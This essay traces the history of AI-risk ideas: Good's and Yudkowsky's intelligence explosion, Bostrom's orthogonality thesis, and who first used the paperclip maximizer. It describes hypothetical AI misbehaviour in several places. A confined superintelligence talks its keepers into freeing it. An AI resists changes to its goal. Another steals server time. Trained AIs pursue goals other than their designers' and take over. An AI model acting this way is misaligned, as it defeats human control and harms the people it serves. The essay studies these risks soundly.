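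Vinge's main addition was the claim that nobody can see past that event. People can outpace natural selection because they try things out in their heads first. An intelligence that did this much faster and better would change the world by means humans have no model of. Vinge thought science fiction writers had noticed this first, because they had to write specific stories about future technology and had begun to run into "an opaque wall across the future".

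This claim is separate from Good's. An intelligence explosion could have a foreseeable result if the machines' goals were known and stayed fixed, and the future could become unpredictable without machines designing better machines. Vinge's claim was also not quite new. Good had written of later machines, all designed by ultraintelligent ones, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz, whom Muehlhauser lists in his timeline, wrote that a merely intelligent man could hardly hope to predict the impact of an ultraintelligent device. Vinge made this unpredictability the defining feature of the event and gave the event a memorable name.

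Taken strictly, the claim would also make safety work pointless, since nobody could know whether a precaution would still hold afterwards. Vinge didn't take it that strictly, and predicted, for example, that confinement would fail. He compared it to being locked in your house by people who think a million times more slowly than you do. You would have a year to think for about every half minute of theirs, and over several years you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. He also expected built-in rules to fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, and competitors would choose more capable, more dangerous machines. He thought competition would bring about the singularity even if every government feared it, but that people still had some freedom to set the initial conditions.

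### Yudkowsky's early essays and "seed AI"

Yudkowsky, who had read Vinge as a teenager, wrote the first version of *Staring into the Singularity* in 1996. The most widely circulated version, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001), opens with the question of what happens if computing speeds double every two years and computer-based AIs are doing the research. His answer was that each doubling makes the researchers twice as fast and so halves the wait for the next one, until after four years the speed is in theory infinite.

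Good's machines become better at designing machines, while these researchers only need to think faster. This makes the argument easier to calculate with, but it depends on a steady trend in hardware. Yudkowsky had apparently written on the Extropians list that computer power doubles every two years. In November 1996 another subscriber, Eugene Leitl, answered in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* that it did not (Leitl, 1996). He wrote that memory bandwidth was hardly rising and that progress would come in jumps, with a long wait for nanotechnology once chipmaking reached its limits. Another difficulty is that chip designers were already using ever faster computers, so the two-year figure already included some of the feedback. The exchange shows that Yudkowsky was using the doubling premise by late 1996, when he was seventeen, although the surviving quotation doesn't include the step about AIs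 doing the research.

Yudkowsky has a better claim to the term "seed AI". On 24 November 1999, another subscriber dismissed talk of "seed AI" becoming humanity's nemesis. Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Re: AI* that he had invented the term, and defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. His critic said that a philosophy list had been discussing "seed AI" about eight months earlier, which he took to mean artificial life. Yudkowsky answered in *Re: seed AI* that he had published the term before that, and that artificial life researchers might have reinvented it with a different meaning. The evidence is his own testimony, but he gave it within a few years of the event, to people who could have contradicted him.

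The concept of a seed AI is a version of Good's idea. In Good's main argument, a machine designs its successor, and he mentioned new equipment, whereas a seed AI improves its own software. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes self-improving programs as a dream of computer scientists since the field began. Yudkowsky's contribution was to treat self-modification as the ordinary route to superintelligence and as something engineers could set out to build.

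In the late 1990s Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence built quickly, because he believed it would be moral. By June 2001 he was treating the intelligence explosion as a design problem. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) sets out the design features and mental architecture that a benevolent AI would need, and its opening chapter on the challenges includes a section on seed AI and the singularity. An AI that can rewrite its source code can also rewrite whatever makes it benevolent, so its designers have to think about what its goals will lead it to keep. Good had said that machines should aim to serve people, but hadn't asked how that aim would survive repeated redesign.

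### Three schools and a debate

By 2007 people used "singularity" in so many senses that they misunderstood each other's arguments. In a post called *Three Major Singularity Schools*, Yudkowsky distinguished three schools of thought. The first, which he associated with Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological change speeds up further change and follows curves smooth enough to extrapolate. The second, Vinge's, concerns the limits of prediction. The third is the intelligence explosion, in which minds improve the technology that produces minds. Yudkowsky listed Good and himself as its advocates.

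He argued that the modest forms of the three ideas support one another but the strong forms conflict. If superhuman intelligence makes the future wholly unpredictable, Kurzweil can't use his curves to date events after it arrives. The distinction also lets someone reject Kurzweil's charts without taking a position on Good's argument. Yudkowsky originated none of the three ideas, but separating them was a real contribution, and it made Good's version easier to examine by itself.

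The next year, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the subject in a long series of posts on a blog to which both contributed. MIRI later published the debate as a book. Hanson didn't dispute that machines could speed up progress enormously. In a 1998 paper he had modeled an economy in which computers running copies of human brains could replace skilled workers, and found that output would double every few months. They disagreed mainly about whether one project could pull ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky thought a single AI might improve itself so quickly that the rest of the world hardly mattered. Hanson expected improvements to come from many places and spread by trade and copying, as innovations usually do, so that the whole economy would speed up together.

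Good's view matched neither Yudkowsky's nor Hanson's. In his 1959 lecture he expected a very short transition, much like Yudkowsky, but one that ended with a great many excellent machines and no single winner. Good did not argue that one system might leave all its rivals behind before anyone could respond, and this doesn't follow from his argument. Whether that could happen matters for safety, because if Hanson is right, people would probably get several chances to correct mistakes.

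### Returns on reinvested intelligence

The debate had rested on intuitions about how fast progress would speed up further progress, and five years later Yudkowsky tried to turn these into a research question. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) examines "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI uses some of its intelligence to gain more, through better algorithms, faster computers or more of them, and can then use those gains in the next round. He asks whether the gains stay large enough to sustain this process.

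Suppose an AI's first round of self-improvement adds 10 points on some scale of ability, and each point gained in one round produces *k* points in the next. If *k* is 0.8, the second round adds 8 points and the third adds 6.4. If *k* is 1.2, they add 12 and 14.4.

| Points produced by each point gained (*k*) | Total gain after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 34 | 45 | 49 |
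| 1.0 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| 1.2 | 74 | 260 | 1,867 |

With *k* at 0.8, the total never passes 50. Each machine in the sequence is better than its predecessor, as Good said it would be, but there is no explosion. With a modestly higher *k*, the gains would grow without limit.

The letter comes from nuclear physics, where *k* is the average number of neutrons each neutron produces. Yudkowsky illustrates it with the first artificial chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. Its *k* was only 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until Fermi's team shut the reaction down after 28 minutes. It grew that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If the prompt neutrons, which come out immediately, had produced the same *k* on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

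The length of a round therefore matters as much as the return. An AI with a *k* of 1.2 that must wait for a new chip factory each round might take decades to get through the table. If it only has to rewrite its software, or buy or steal time on other people's servers, it might finish in a week. Yudkowsky uses "intelligence explosion" only for the case where *k* is well above one and the rounds are short.

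He sets out two alternatives. In the "intelligence fizzle", each further step in performance takes exponentially more computing power, so returns grow only as the logarithm of the effort. An AI that puts in 1,000 units of work gains about 6.9 units (using natural logarithms). Adding those to the original 1,000 raises the next gain only from 6.908 to 6.915, and after that it barely changes. In the "intelligence combustion", *k* is just above one, as it seems to have been for the world economy, and AI gradually raises the growth rate without any single system mattering much. He attributes roughly this view to Hanson but notes that Hanson hadn't confirmed the description was fair.

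He bases his case for the explosion partly on human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not become drastically harder to find. He adds that people developed farming, science and computers without being able to use any of the gains to make their brains larger or faster, whereas an AI could do that. In a footnote he calls the evolutionary comparison "incredibly oversimplified", and he treats it at greater length later in the paper. It is at best indirect evidence, because it concerns how hard it was for natural selection to improve brains, and engineers improving software may meet quite different obstacles.

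Yudkowsky presented the whole subject as an open problem and did not claim to have measured *k* or proved that it exceeds one. He proposed that each side write down its assumed curve of returns, so that historical evidence could count against it. He quotes two earlier writers who had seen the gap. Anders Sandberg noted in a 2010 survey of growth models that there was no model of how an intelligence explosion could occur. Chalmers had identified nearly the same question as the key issue, asking whether an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. The 2013 paper is an early attempt at a formal treatment and a thorough statement of what such a treatment would need, but it does not provide the theory itself.

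### Who claims the idea for Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky himself credits the idea to Good. The abstract of his 2013 paper opens with the words "I. J. Good's thesis", and the paper's main text begins by quoting Good's paragraph. Yudkowsky ends the quotation with a full stop after "the last invention that man need ever make", but Good's sentence goes on to add the condition that the machine be docile. The omission doesn't affect the paper's argument, which is about growth rates and deliberately sets aside an AI's goals. But someone who knew Good only from this quotation might think that concern about control was a later addition.

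Other writers also credit Good. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* does so in its title. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom is more careful and writes that Good "might have been the first" to state the essentials, which allows that von Neumann may have done so earlier. An extract on Gizmodo from James Barrat's book about AI risk calls Good's paragraph a simple and elegant proof, though "argument" would be more accurate because the paragraph leaves questions about returns open.

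Goertzel comes closest to an opposing claim when he says that Yudkowsky had already put forward every Big Idea in Bostrom's book. But this only compares Yudkowsky with Bostrom, and nobody doubts that Yudkowsky was writing about self-improving AI well before the book came out in 2014. When MIRI published the debate with Hanson, it described Yudkowsky as the foremost researcher on recursive self-improvement, meaning an AI's repeated improvement of its own abilities, but that doesn't imply he thought of the idea first.

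Yudkowsky has a stronger claim to being the first to build a program of safety research on the idea. Good had made the connection by 1959, but he wrote only a few sentences about it at a time, in papers on other subjects, and in 1970 he only proposed an association. Yudkowsky had an institute, and by 2001 he had written a full-length document on how to give a self-modifying AI good goals. He also spread the idea to people who were unlikely to come across a 1965 volume on computing. In 2023 the programmer George Hotz included *Staring into the Singularity* in a list of five links that had shaped how he thinks.

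## Orthogonality: from Hume to Bostrom's 2012 thesis

According to the orthogonality thesis, a machine with any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, so an intelligence explosion would not by itself determine what the machines' goals would be. Yudkowsky, one of the two people with the best claim to the thesis, spent years arguing against it. In the late 1990s he expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out what is right and then do it.

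### Hume's part

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–1740) that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. You may believe that it is raining and that an umbrella would keep you dry, but you will pick up the umbrella only if you also want to stay dry. We use reason to discover facts and work out means, but the desire has to come from somewhere else. Hume concluded that a desire isn't contrary to reason just because it is monstrous, and gave the example of preferring the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online encyclopedia article whose main editor was Yudkowsky, treats this remark as the philosophical counterpart of the thesis.

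Hume was writing about people, however. He didn't consider intelligence far above the human level or claim that a mind could exist for every possible desire, and his account of morality relies on people having much the same feelings. He could also be right about belief and desire even if the orthogonality thesis is false. Perhaps no very intelligent mind could work without curiosity, for example. Reasoning would not have produced that curiosity, so Hume's view would still hold, but a large class of goals would be impossible for very intelligent machines.

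Hume's view does answer one objection to the thesis, which is that a very intelligent machine would come to believe that cruelty is wrong, and that this belief would make it kind. If Hume is right, the belief wouldn't be enough. Bostrom uses Hume this way in the 2012 paper, then explains why the thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view.

Even if some beliefs motivate people by themselves, a machine might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, much as a smoker's craving can override the belief that smoking is a bad idea. It might also become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs, if prediction and planning don't require them. Or its design might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a human belief or desire, and it could still pursue whatever goal its makers chose.

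Bostrom treats objective morality similarly. He allows that moral facts may exist and that anyone who fully understood them would be moved to act on them. But he argues that a machine could still plan superbly without whatever faculty is needed to understand them that way.

### Yudkowsky changes his mind

In September 2008 Yudkowsky wrote a series of blog posts about his old mistakes. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* describes an argument from 1997, when he wanted to go beyond saying that a superintelligence would probably be moral and prove that building one was right.

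The argument starts from the possibility that life has no meaning, in which case every outcome is worth zero. If there is a 90% chance of this, the expected value of building a superintelligence is 0.9 × 0 plus 0.1 times its value in a world where life does have meaning. The meaningless case also adds zero to every alternative, so it never changes which option is best, and we can ignore it. Since people have failed for thousands of years to discover what the meaning is, we need a superintelligence to find out. Anyone who warns that it might wipe us out must be saying either that wiping us out is right or that nothing is right, in which case building it isn't wrong.

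Yudkowsky later thought the worst mistake was assuming, without noticing, that any mind that understands what is right must be compelled to do it. Without that assumption, it is also possible that some things really matter and a machine knows this but still kills everyone.

Yudkowsky had heard something like Hume's point and rejected it. When people told him that you can't get an "ought" from pure logic, he replied that by the same reasoning nothing could exist, since every real thing would have to come from another real thing. He also recalled that someone had objected that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person, and that he had dismissed this as denial. So for this idea, at least, he didn't start from nothing, because other people had put part of it to him. This is his own recollection from about a decade later, but it is unflattering, so it is easier to believe than most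 claimants' memories.

Yudkowsky's doubts began in 2000. *That Tiny Note of Discord* says it occurred to him that some people might prefer that an AI not kill them, even if life is meaningless. Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute, would probably be one of them, and Yudkowsky didn't want Atkins to regret helping him. Yudkowsky began to work out a fallback morality that programmers could build into an AI, in case superintelligences don't get their motives from pure logic.

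At first he saw this as a small repair. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he describes the Friendly AI of 2001 as a contingency plan for an unlikely event. It let him admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then a 20% chance, without having to rethink his strategy. Even in 2002 he wasn't sure that his 1997 plan would have failed.

*My Naturalistic Awakening* says he finally gave up the old view because of a science fiction story he was trying to write. The story involved a physical effect that forces a particular outcome with no mind choosing it. Until then he had thought of human intelligence and natural selection as opposites, and this third case made him ask what all three had in common. He concluded that each is an "optimization process", something that pushes the future into a narrow range of possibilities.

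He now pictured a mind as having one part that predicts the results of each action and another that ranks those results. With a different ranking, the same machinery would steer toward a different future. He also saw that his 1997 design, so far as it was coherent enough to do anything, would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

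This change most likely happened in 2003, give or take a year. Yudkowsky warns that he isn't sure of the order of events, or even of the year. He places the change after a paper he was writing in 2002, and asks how he could have missed something so obvious for six years, which gives 2003 if he is counting from 1997. A reader who apparently followed his work at the time remembered most of it happening about a year earlier. He had certainly adopted the new vocabulary by May 2004, when he suggested in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate term than "Artificial Intelligence".

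### "Beyond Anthropomorphism"

*Creating Friendly AI* came out in June 2001, so by his own account Yudkowsky wrote it while he still half believed the old view. Its fourth chapter, "Beyond Anthropomorphism", comes closest to orthogonality.

Yudkowsky argues there that people expect machines to have human motives for no good reason. A man who is punched in the nose will want to hit back, but a young AI that is attacked might conclude only that it should stand somewhere else next time. The human urge to retaliate is a complicated instinct that evolved because it discouraged further attacks, and instincts like that don't appear in source code by accident. An AI without that instinct might still hit back, but only if it worked out that doing so served its goals.

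He says much the same about selfishness. Evolution works mainly on individuals, so it produces minds whose goals revolve around themselves, but a designed mind need not have such goals. An unselfish AI would not be suppressing selfish impulses, because nobody would have given it any. Barring a malfunction, it would be no more inclined to slant its beliefs in its own favor than in favor of a tadpole.

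Much of this is reassuring. Yudkowsky wanted readers to stop worrying about resentful machines that rebel, and thought Hollywood had taught them to worry about the wrong things. He also mentions some dangerous goals. A traffic-control AI might run over pedestrians to keep the traffic moving, because it had never considered that this was bad. He imagines other AIs with "really odd goals like building a 200-foot cheesecake", and some with the goal of exterminating humanity, and says that any of them, if intelligent enough, would discover the value of alliances.

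The chapter contains about half of the orthogonality thesis. Yudkowsky argues that intelligence doesn't bring any particular human motive with it, but his argument allows that it might bring something else, such as the true morality he had believed in four years earlier. In the cheesecake remark, he assumes that an intelligent AI can have an absurd goal. But he is discussing machines roughly equal to people, which would need allies, and he doesn't argue for the assumption or extend it to superintelligence.

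The end of the chapter even gives some support to the opposite view. Yudkowsky writes that a Friendly AI must be able to choose between moralities, so that it can find "the true philosophy of Friendliness" despite any mistakes by its programmers. But programmers would have to build that ability in, so he no longer expected it to come automatically with intelligence. This fits his later statement that in 2001 he didn't think he knew whether a superintelligence devoted to paperclips was possible.

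### The idea in print, 2003 to 2010

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) wrote that it seems "perfectly possible" for a superintelligence to have a single, completely arbitrary goal, and used paperclips as his example. He also wrote that so far as ethics is a matter of reasoning, a superintelligence would be better at it than people are, but that its designers would still have to choose its motives. This separates knowing what is good from caring about it, which Yudkowsky had conflated in his 1997 argument. But Bostrom's paper is only a few pages long, and he states the point without really arguing for it.

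In his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković, Yudkowsky asks the reader to picture a map of all possible minds. Every human mind fits inside one tiny circle, and an AI could be almost anywhere else. On this view, there is no single answer to the question of what AIs will want.

He illustrates the mistake with the covers of old science fiction magazines that show a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists seem to have thought of her as attractive in herself, but attraction depends on the mind of the observer. People who find their own goals obviously sensible can make the same mistake by assuming that any intelligent being would share them.

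The 2008 chapter also uses cheesecakes as an example. A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but it doesn't follow that the future will be full of them, because the superintelligence would have to want them. Yudkowsky thought many predictions about AI, both hopeful and fearful, make the same mistake of inferring what a machine would do from what it could do.

The map is a good reason to doubt any claim that all AIs will want a certain thing. Arbital notes that if a million bits are enough to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible descriptions, so a statement about every mind has that many chances to be false. But the map is weak support for orthogonality, because it doesn't show how intelligent each mind is. Someone who believed that intelligence leads to goodness could accept the map and add that the most intelligent minds are all in one corner of it. Arbital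 concedes a similar point, that the same reasoning implies some minds believe 2 + 2 = 5, and nobody would conclude that those minds could be brilliant.

Other writers had joined in by 2010. Muehlhauser and Helm, both then at the Singularity Institute, list several who had argued that a very powerful AI could be disastrous if its goals differed from ours. They include Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman, whose 2010 paper has a version of the thesis as its title, *Superintelligence Does Not Imply Benevolence*. They also include Chalmers, whose 2010 paper on the singularity contrasted the traditions of Hume and Immanuel Kant. As he described them, Hume held that a being with any degree of intelligence and rationality could have any values, while Kant held that some values are more rational than others. Chalmers's description of Hume's view is very nearly the orthogonality thesis, although he didn't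 use that name and presented the view as one side of an open debate.

### Bostrom's version

The 2012 paper opens with the same space of possible minds. Bostrom observes that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have been very different people, yet someone looking at their brains side by side might not be able to tell them apart. An AI could differ from both of them far more than they differed from each other. Its only fundamental goal might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, a Philippine island, or to calculate the digits of pi forever. Bostrom adds that an AI with such a simple goal would be easier to build than one with human values. This claim about which goals are likely goes beyond the thesis itself.

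Bostrom then adds the scale that the map lacked, asking readers to imagine a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point is a logically possible agent. His thesis is that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Orthogonal axes meet at right angles, so you can move along one without moving along the other.

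Real systems could still cluster in one part of the graph, even if almost any combination of intelligence and goal is possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis doesn't imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, even for people who knew how to build one.

He also allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated set of goals. For an agent to really have a goal, the goal may need to be connected to how it makes decisions, which may also take some processing power or intelligence. And a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

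The thesis depends heavily on Bostrom's narrow sense of "intelligence", as skill at finding means to ends. To show how little this includes, he borrows an imaginary man from Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday, even though he will suffer as much as anyone when Tuesday comes.

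Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because his argument depends only on the claim that the man need not be stupid. The man might be extremely clever at moving all his pains to Tuesdays. If so, intelligence in Bostrom's sense doesn't rule out even this goal, though a fuller kind of rationality might.

Müller and Cannon, the critics Häggström answered in 2021, thought that such a narrow definition conflicts with a later step in the usual argument for danger, which says that a superintelligence would outdo people in virtually every field. They argued that ethics is one of those fields, so the machine should be able to see that killing everyone is wrong and change its goal.

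Häggström replies that a superintelligence could consider the idea, just as it could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese. Whether it would accept the idea depends on whether the idea is true, and a machine whose only goal is to win at the board game Go would take "bad" to mean "likely to lose me games of Go". He admits this assumes that no objective sense of "bad" could change the machine's mind, and he leaves that question partly open. The thesis is therefore well supported if "intelligence" means skill at achieving goals, but more open to dispute if it includes an understanding of morality.

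### Armstrong's defense

Bostrom had argued for the thesis only briefly, and his Oxford colleague Armstrong gave it a whole paper, *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). Armstrong credits Bostrom with formalizing the thesis but says it is false if taken literally. For example, an agent that wants to be much less efficient will soon stop being intelligent, and it is hard to see how it became intelligent in the first place. An agent also couldn't function if it needed twenty years to check what its goal was. Armstrong therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are unmanageably complicated, and claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal. For agents that people could actually build, he defends the weaker claim that high intelligence constrains their goals very little.

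One of Armstrong's arguments uses AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect reward-seeking agent, which no real computer could run. Since AIXI will pursue whatever reward its designer specifies, intelligence and goals are independent in this idealized case. Armstrong then imagines asking a similar super-agent to design a machine that could exist in our world and would serve the same goal. If the super-agent could succeed, such a machine is possible.

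Armstrong also argues that anyone who rejects the thesis has to believe there is some goal that no efficient machine could have. On that view, a whole society with a million years, vast resources and a strong reason to build a machine with that goal would be bound to fail, and no training or evolution could produce one either. The society couldn't even pursue the goal effectively itself, which he thinks contradicts everything we know about human nature.

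I find that last point more convincing than the one about AIXI.

 

Arbital points out that a computable version of AIXI can care only about functions of its own sense data, such as a reward signal, and that it would be hard to adapt the design to want huge diamonds in the world. People, by contrast, pursue all sorts of goals when someone pays or threatens them. But a society working under threat still has its own final goals, so its example shows only that the planning can be done. It takes a further argument to show that a mind could want the result for its own sake.

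Armstrong knew that some readers would find the thesis too obvious to need defending, but he cited recent authors who had denied it, including A. Kornai, who took seriously an argument that every rational agent must respect the freedom and well-being of others. He saw the thesis mainly as a warning to AI designers that they can't count on intelligence to produce good goals.

### The strong form

The Arbital article, part of which dates from early 2017, goes further with a thought experiment in which aliens credibly offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty estimating how many paperclips a plan would produce, or looking for plans that would produce more. We would also keep eating, because we would make few paperclips if we starved.

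In its weak form, the thesis is that at least one possible mind would do all this without pay, because it wants paperclips. In its strong form, the thesis is also that such a mind needn't be twisted, inefficient or especially complicated, because having a goal adds no difficulty beyond that of working out how to achieve it. The strong form doesn't cover goals that nobody could achieve however much they were paid, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

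Bostrom's thesis could still be true if wanting paperclips made a machine less capable, but the strong form could not. For example, a machine might be able to keep wanting paperclips only if it had a blind spot that kept it from noticing how pointless they are, and that blind spot might also make it a worse scientist. The danger would then be smaller, because machines with more sensible goals would have an advantage.

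Arbital uses a modest version of Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought" to argue against such a disadvantage. How many paperclips a plan would produce is a question of fact, which a machine can answer without judging whether paperclips are worth having. The same distinction answers the comparison with 2 + 2 = 5, because a false belief about arithmetic would make a machine's predictions worse and an odd preference would not.

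In the comments, Paul Christiano objected to Yudkowsky's 99% confidence in the thesis. He wrote that this figure is "clearly crazy" if the claim is that a machine with any goal can be fully efficient. For example, a large AI might need constant effort to stop processes inside it from spreading for their own sake, and an AI with very simple values might need less effort. Christiano thought human values were more likely than a goal of making paperclips to make an AI less efficient, so a failure of orthogonality would probably be bad news.

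He didn't expect the penalty to be catastrophic. In a rough model of two projects racing to take over the world, where luck greatly affects productivity, a project that was 5% less productive would still win about 48% of the time.

### Did Bostrom only supply a label?

Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in 2012 and gave the first precise formulation of it, although Armstrong soon had to narrow that formulation. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter is probably the first substantial published argument for the idea that focused on AI. Fox and Shulman, and then Bostrom, made the case more directly.

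The first statement is harder to assign. Yudkowsky assumed in 2001 that an intelligent AI could have an absurd goal, but he wasn't yet sure that a superintelligence could. Bostrom said in print in 2003 that it could, at about the time Yudkowsky seems to have reached the same conclusion. The dates are so close that an old email could easily change who appears to have been first.

An admirer of Yudkowsky could still argue that the idea was his, and that Bostrom only added the name "orthogonality" and the description of intelligence and goals as two axes. Bostrom's 2012 paper begins with the space of possible minds and quotes the passage about monsters on magazine covers from Yudkowsky's chapter. Häggström also traced the thesis to that chapter, at least in implicit form.

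But Yudkowsky's map shows only that minds could vary enormously, which leaves open the possibility that the most intelligent ones all want the same thing. Bostrom's thesis rules this out by making a claim about intelligence and goals together. Bostrom also said what he meant by intelligence, listed exceptions, and explained why the thesis could hold even if Hume were wrong or morality were objective, none of which follows from the map. He had already stated the central idea in 2003, so he didn't need the 2008 chapter to get it.

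That last reply doesn't show that he reached the idea without Yudkowsky's help. The 2003 paper cites *Creating Friendly AI*, and the two men had been on the same email list for years.

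## The paperclip maximizer: a dispute that can be dated

The best-known illustration of the orthogonality thesis is the paperclip maximizer, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both have a claim to the idea. Their earliest surviving texts on it date from 2003 and are less than five months apart, so the case is a good test of how far documents can settle who came first.

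### The two texts

On 11 March 2003, Yudkowsky wrote on the Extropians list that hostile AIs would disturb him less if he thought they had any of the qualities under discussion, apart from "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He didn't explain the paperclips or present them as a new idea. In the same thread he gave an existing mathematical model, AIXI-tl, as an example of such a mind. AIXI-tl is a version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length, and he thought it could be extremely capable and permanently hostile without being conscious.

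Paperclips come up twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Bostrom first uses them as an example of an arbitrary goal, and adds that the AI would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later he imagines well-meaning programmers who make a big mistake in designing an AI's goal system, so that it turns the whole Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. He lists this risk beside two others, an AI that serves only its creators and a false utopia that has lost something essential to human life. Even so, he concludes that the safest course is probably to build superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care, because it could protect people from other dangers such as nanotechnology weapons.

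Bostrom's paper therefore has a cause, a goal and a catastrophe, while Yudkowsky's sentence has only the goal and the hostility.

Yudkowsky's offhand manner is hard to interpret. He may have been alluding to an example that the list's readers already knew, in which case he or someone else had used it earlier. A user of LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, suggested that he was referring to Bostrom's paper. But the paper wasn't public yet, so Yudkowsky would have had to see a draft or hear about the example from Bostrom. He may also have made it up as he typed and left it unexplained because an infinite number of paperclips is obviously a pointless thing to want.

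### When Bostrom wrote his paper

The fullest reconstruction of the dates is a LessWrong comment by a user who had Claude, an Anthropic AI model, do the research. Claude can get such details wrong, but most of these come from public records that anyone can look up.

According to the reconstruction, Bostrom presented the paper at a conference in Baden-Baden, Germany, held from 28 July to 2 August 2003. The paper is missing from the Internet Archive's 29 July copy of his homepage but appears in the 5 August copy. The archive's copies of the paper from August 2003, December 2003 and April 2004 are identical, so Bostrom didn't add the paperclips to the web version between August 2003 and April 2004.

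These dates show only when the paper became public. Conference organizers usually want papers months in advance, so Bostrom could easily have written the paperclip passages before 11 March. He cites one work dated 2003, which suggests he was still working on the paper that year, but he may have written the paperclip passages before he added that reference. He describes the web text as a slightly revised version of the printed one, so the wording in the conference volume may differ.

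### Searching the archives

The reconstruction reports a search that found no mention of paperclips before March 2003 in the Extropians archive or in SL4, which has 21,302 messages going back to February 2000. The search is now easier to repeat. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* introduces a tool for browsing about 130,000 messages from roughly eight years of the old list, and its makers later extended it to 256,000 messages over twenty years. One former subscriber recalled a gap of about a year and a half between the old archive and its successor, but this probably doesn't matter here, because the old archive includes the March 2003 message and the gap should come after it.

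The reconstruction's search missed at least one message, so its failure to find something is weaker evidence that it doesn't exist. Yudkowsky was arguing about paperclips on SL4 with another subscriber, Keith Henson, on 15 February 2004, but the reconstruction dates the first discussion there to June 2004. Henson thought the AI might start to consider what paperclips are for. It might switch from metal to plastic, or give up on fastening paper and make magnetic storage instead. Yudkowsky replied, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?"

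That exchange came too late to affect the order of the two 2003 texts. But a search that missed it could also have missed something from 2001 or 2002. Henson wrote "paper clips" in his message, which a search for "paperclip" wouldn't find. And no search of the lists would find a private email or a conversation.

### What Yudkowsky remembers

In February 2018, the writer Sam Harris asked Yudkowsky on his podcast whether the thought experiment came from Bostrom. Yudkowsky answered, "As far as I know, it's me," but added that it could still be Bostrom, according to MIRI's transcript, *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018). He said that someone had searched the archives of the mailing list where the idea plausibly began, and that if it did begin there, he was the first to say "paperclips".

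The surviving texts support this claim. It is also a careful one, based on a search as well as his memory and limited to one mailing list.

Yudkowsky also told Harris that the example came from his reply to someone who had asked what right people have to constrain things smarter than themselves, which would surely create something worthwhile. He had answered that an AI might well end up with an effectively random goal, and that the best way to satisfy it might happen to be a tiny molecular shape that looks like a paperclip.

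The March 2003 message fits the first half of this story fairly well, since Yudkowsky seems to have been answering someone who expected hostile AIs to have some redeeming qualities. It fits the second half less well, because the sentence about paperclips doesn't mention molecules or random goals.

Yudkowsky evidently believes that he wrote another message. In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find the original, which he thought he had sent to Extropians or SL4. He described it as the message in which he first talked about losing control of an AI's goal and ending up with tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. Nobody seems to have claimed the money publicly. The offer is good evidence that he sincerely remembers such a message, but not that his memory is accurate. The archives are public and easy to search, so the lack of a winner counts slightly against him.

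### What Bostrom and Yudkowsky meant by it

The two men also seem to have used the example to make different points. Alignment researchers distinguish between outer and inner alignment failures. In an outer failure, the programmers give the AI the wrong goal, and it pursues that goal. In an inner failure, the programmers have a good goal in mind, but training produces an AI that pursues a different one.

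Suppose a company trains an AI to follow instructions safely and rewards it whenever its behavior looks right. Many goals could produce such behavior during training, and some of them would stop matching the company's intentions once the AI became powerful enough to do as it liked. An AI with one of those goals might satisfy it most efficiently, per gram of matter, by building some microscopic shape that nobody had ever thought about. Describing the goal more carefully helps with the first kind of failure but wouldn't prevent this one.

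Yudkowsky says he always meant the second kind. He complained to Harris that people had turned his example into a story about an AI that runs a paperclip factory and takes over the universe. In his view, the people building advanced AI aren't foolish enough to tell it to make paperclips. He thinks the hard part is getting an AI to have any particular goal and keep it. He chose paperclips to stand for something worthless even to someone trying to be very open-minded about what might have value.

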